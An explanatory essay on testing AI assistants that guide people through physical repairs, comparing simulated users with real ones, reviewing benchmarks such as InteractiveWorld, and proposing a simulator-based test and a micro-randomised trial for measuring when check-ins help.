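Average success can hide a simulator's errors in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-4o handled shopping problems brought by people and by simulated users. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success with a simulated user averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, it averaged 45.2%. But on tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of people.

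Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was the main cause of 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. If simulated users make fewer mistakes than people, a test that uses them will understate how useful check-ins are.

The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator predicted the second group's results less accurately. A home-repair assistant tested on one group of users could therefore misread reports from another.

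A simulator's ratings of the assistant are also poor evidence of the burden on users, because a simulator doesn't have to interrupt a physical task to reply. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people and GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations, and GPT-5.1 gave considerably higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again.

Realism scores may not reveal any of this. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users and applied four existing sets of quality measures. None detected more than six of the faults, and some combined scores rose when the simulated user was instructed to approve broken work. The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten.

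### InteractiveWorld

Most of these tests are set in customer service. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) is closer to the tap job. It simulates a home and workplace where one model guides another through physical tasks. The model playing the person, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sees the scene, reads the assistant's guidance and chooses from 36 kinds of action, such as walking, grabbing, opening and pouring. The simulator carries out the action and shows both models the result.

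At the end, a program checks the state of the objects, such as whether the pizza is in the oven and the fridge is closed. The assistant passes only if every required condition holds, even if it announced that the job was done. The simulated person completed all the tasks with a perfect assistant and none without an assistant, so the scores reflect the assistant's guidance.

Claude Fable 5.1 did best of the 12 models tested, with 41.7% of the 120 tasks. No other model passed more than 33.3%.

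| Type of task | Example | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Put away 14 chemical bottles and clear up broken glass | 20% |
| Planning | Cook for guests with allergies in 30 minutes | 25% |
| Accessibility | Help a blind person clean a kitchen | 30% |
| Finding | Find tools stored in another room | 40% |
| Prevention | Warn someone leaving home that the fridge is open | 50% |
| Decision | Choose the cheaper of two quotes | 85% |

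There are 20 tasks of each type, so a single task moves a score by five points. That is too little to explain the difference in scores between choosing a quote and guiding someone through a long job. People also wasted effort on the long jobs. Even when Claude Fable 5.1 successfully helped a blind person, it led them through 6.75 times as many actions as a perfect assistant would have.

The assistant in this test sees what the person sees. Between 70% and 86% of the first mistakes in failed tasks came from misreading the scene or forgetting what had happened in it, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would do with typed reports alone. Without being told to, some models asked the person to look around or turn over a package to show its label, which suggests that they can recognise when they need more evidence.

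The simulated person is also too reliable for a test of check-ins. They are told to follow the assistant's guidance, and the simulator carries out any action that is physically possible. When an action isn't possible, the person gets a clear reason. The test therefore never includes a valve that keeps leaking after the person closes it, or a person who says "done" without having turned the valve.

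A developer could turn off the assistant's camera and run the same tasks again. The person would still do the work, so the drop in success would measure the effect of the assistant not seeing it. The no-user comparison in *τ²-Bench* could not isolate this effect. The developer could then have the person make mistakes and give false reports.

### A test built for check-ins

No published test seems to combine an assistant that can't see, a person who makes mistakes, and reports that may be wrong. One could work like this for the tap:

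1. A program keeps track of the true state of the job, as in the simulated training jobs, and the assistant never sees it.
2. The assistant sends one or more steps, and a language model playing the person decides what to attempt.
3. The program makes attempts fail at a set rate, such as the earlier 4% of steps for a beginner.
4. The program also decides whether the person notices a mistake without being asked. They always notice a spraying joint but rarely a slow leak.
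5. If the assistant checks in, the program decides what the person reports. Vague questions miss more faults than specific ones, at rates such as those in the earlier valve example.
6. The language model puts that report into words but can't change it.

The fifth stage is the weakest because it requires working out what the assistant is asking the person to look at. *AppWorld-UL* has a similar stage, in which a language model matches each question to a list of facts that the user knows. Chen and colleagues read 312 of the model's replies and judged only four wrong.

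Unexpected questions are harder for a simulated person to answer. Reviewers for *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found fault with three of 89 simulated answers. Two of the three came when the agent asked something unnecessary and the simulator had to improvise. The program should therefore store many ordinary facts about the kitchen and let the simulated person say "I can't tell" about the rest.

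Nobody knows the true rates of mistakes and false reports, so the developer should run the test at several different rates. An assistant that does well only when 95% of reports are true isn't ready to guide a beginner through a plumbing repair.

**Matched tasks** would show whether the assistant asks for the right reason. The two tasks in each pair use nearly the same words but differ in one fact that decides whether a check-in is worthwhile:

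| A check-in is worthwhile | A check-in isn't worthwhile |
|---|---|
| The person has closed two old valves and is about to disconnect the pipes | The same, but they have already watched the open tap stay dry for a minute |
| They are about to cut the new worktop | They are about to cut a scrap board for practice |
| They sealed the tap at an unknown time and want to use the sink | They sealed it two days ago and want to use the sink |

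An assistant that always asks gets every task in the left-hand column right and every task in the right-hand column wrong, and one that never asks does the reverse. Only an assistant that uses the fact can get both tasks in a pair right. Good pairs take time to write. Chen and colleagues altered existing tasks in much the same way and spent about six hours on each alteration.

**Scoring against the best schedule** puts the results on a common scale. Because the developer set the error rates, a program can work out which check-ins would give the lowest expected loss, using the dynamic programming described earlier. The score is then

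(loss without check-ins − loss with this assistant) ÷ (loss without check-ins − loss with the best schedule)

All losses are in minutes and include the time spent replying. An assistant that matches the best schedule scores 1, and one that only matches silence scores 0. With the figures in the earlier table, the best schedule is to ask about the valves and joints, for a loss of 9.4 minutes. Asking only about the valves scores 0.64, asking only about the joints scores 0.36, and asking at all 17 places scores −0.88. Unlike Ask-F1, this score reflects how much time each check-in saves.

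The program must choose the best schedule using only what an assistant could know. If it could see the hidden valves, it would check in only on the jobs with a leak, and no real assistant could match its schedule.

The developer can also measure the value of a single check-in by saving the state of the job just before it and running the rest twice, once with the check-in and once without. The hidden faults should be the same in both runs. One pair of runs proves little, since most check-ins find no fault, but the average difference over many pairs shows how much the check-in helps.

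Before trusting the test, the developer should try it on deliberately bad assistants, much as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted faults in simulated users. One assistant might never check in, another might check in after every step, and a third might ask only "All good?" If the third scores as well as an assistant that asks a specific question, such as what comes out of the tap, the simulated person is reporting too accurately.

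### A trial with people

All the rates in such a test are guesses until someone measures them with real people. Mobile health researchers have a suitable method called a *micro-randomised trial*. For example, an exercise app might decide at random, several times a day, whether to suggest a walk. The researchers then compare what people do after a suggestion with what the same people do without one.

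For check-ins, each point between two steps could be a decision point. The assistant would choose at random between asking the person for a report, giving them a self-check and going on to the next step. The researchers would record whether the person found any error before continuing, how long they took, whether they skipped a step and whether they stopped replying.

Randomising check-ins many times per person produces far more evidence than randomising once. Suppose 200 people each pass 10 decision points, with a check-in at half of them, and 4% of the steps before these points go wrong. That gives about 40 errors before a check-in and 40 before no check-in. If people catch 80% of errors when asked and 30% when not, they would catch about 32 errors with check-ins and 12 without. With only one decision point per person, the same rates would give about three and one, a difference that could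 easily be due to chance. Errors by the same person tend to be correlated, so the trial with 10 decision points per person would be somewhat less precise than its counts imply.

Researchers need a way to check each step that doesn't rely on the reports they are studying. They could build a practice sink with sensors in the joints and hide the readings from the assistant. The sensors would show how often people said a step was fine when it wasn't. The sink would draw from a small tank, so a leak would spill a litre of water instead of flooding a kitchen.

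Every participant should get the check before any step that could injure someone. Researchers can still randomise its wording, for example between "Has the water stopped?" and "What comes out when you open the tap?", provided that a supervisor or a sensor prevents harm if the answer is wrong.

Comparing single decision points can miss effects that build up over the job. The first check-in may teach a person to test every later joint without being asked, which would make the later check-ins look useless. Similar learning may have occurred in the study by Bellos and colleagues, where each person did the same task three times with different help. Without any help, people completed 20% of tasks on their first attempt but 67% after an earlier attempt with the assistant. Some of that improvement must come from ordinary practice. Easy questions can also make people less careful if they start answering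 without looking.

The trial should therefore also randomly assign people to complete a whole job with no optional check-ins, with two or with many. Comparing these groups would show the total effect of check-ins on success, time and annoyance. A few weeks later, the researchers could offer everyone a second repair and let them choose how often the assistant checks in.

A trial with beginners would show how often they misjudge a drip, whether a question makes them lose their place, and after how many questions they stop replying. A simulator can't show this because its answers are only what the developer put in. People who know that researchers are watching may be more careful and patient than they would be at home, so the trial would probably underestimate how many give up.

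Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For check-ins, the trial with people could also supply the error and reporting rates for the simulated person. The developer could then test each new model on thousands of simulated sinks, and repeat the trial with people when the assistants or their users have changed enough to put those rates in doubt.
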